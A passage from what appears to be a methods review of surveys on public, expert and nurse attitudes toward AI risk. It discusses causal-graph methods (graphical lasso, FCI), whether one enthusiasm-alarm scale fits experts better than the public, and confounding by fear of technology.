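| Sun and colleagues | 1,828 nurses in China | Unease about AI, threat to patient safety | Graphical lasso | No arrows |

None of these studies measured K, and none measured T separately from other judgements. The questions related to A and D mostly measure broad attitudes, and no study asked for a probability of catastrophe. Even a perfect graph of these answers could not show whether people infer D from A.

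The studies suggest that a single scale from enthusiasm to alarm describes experts better than the public. Field's clusters look like opposite ends of one scale, whereas the nurses' hopes and worries were nearly unrelated, and about a fifth of Germans saw AI as both a risk and an opportunity. Flanders and Nungsari cite a long-standing finding in political science that ordinary citizens' opinions are less tightly connected than those of political elites. Experts' beliefs about AI may likewise be more strongly correlated than the public's, because experts have read more of the arguments that link one belief to another and are more likely to belong to communities that share a set of views. The difference could also come from the questions, since no two of these surveys asked the same ones.

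There is some evidence for general outlooks as causes, but the associations are modest. Fear of technology accounts for about 13% of the variance in the nurses' negative attitudes, which is enough to create false edges in a large survey that doesn't measure this fear. A survey of the four beliefs would be more useful if it also measured optimism about science, fear of technology and interest in AI.

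Both studies that published graphs with arrows used methods that assume no hidden common causes, so neither could have found a shared disposition. The German survey is in a public archive, so an analyst could run FCI on it without imposing the ordering of opinions and exposure to see which of the published arrows remain.
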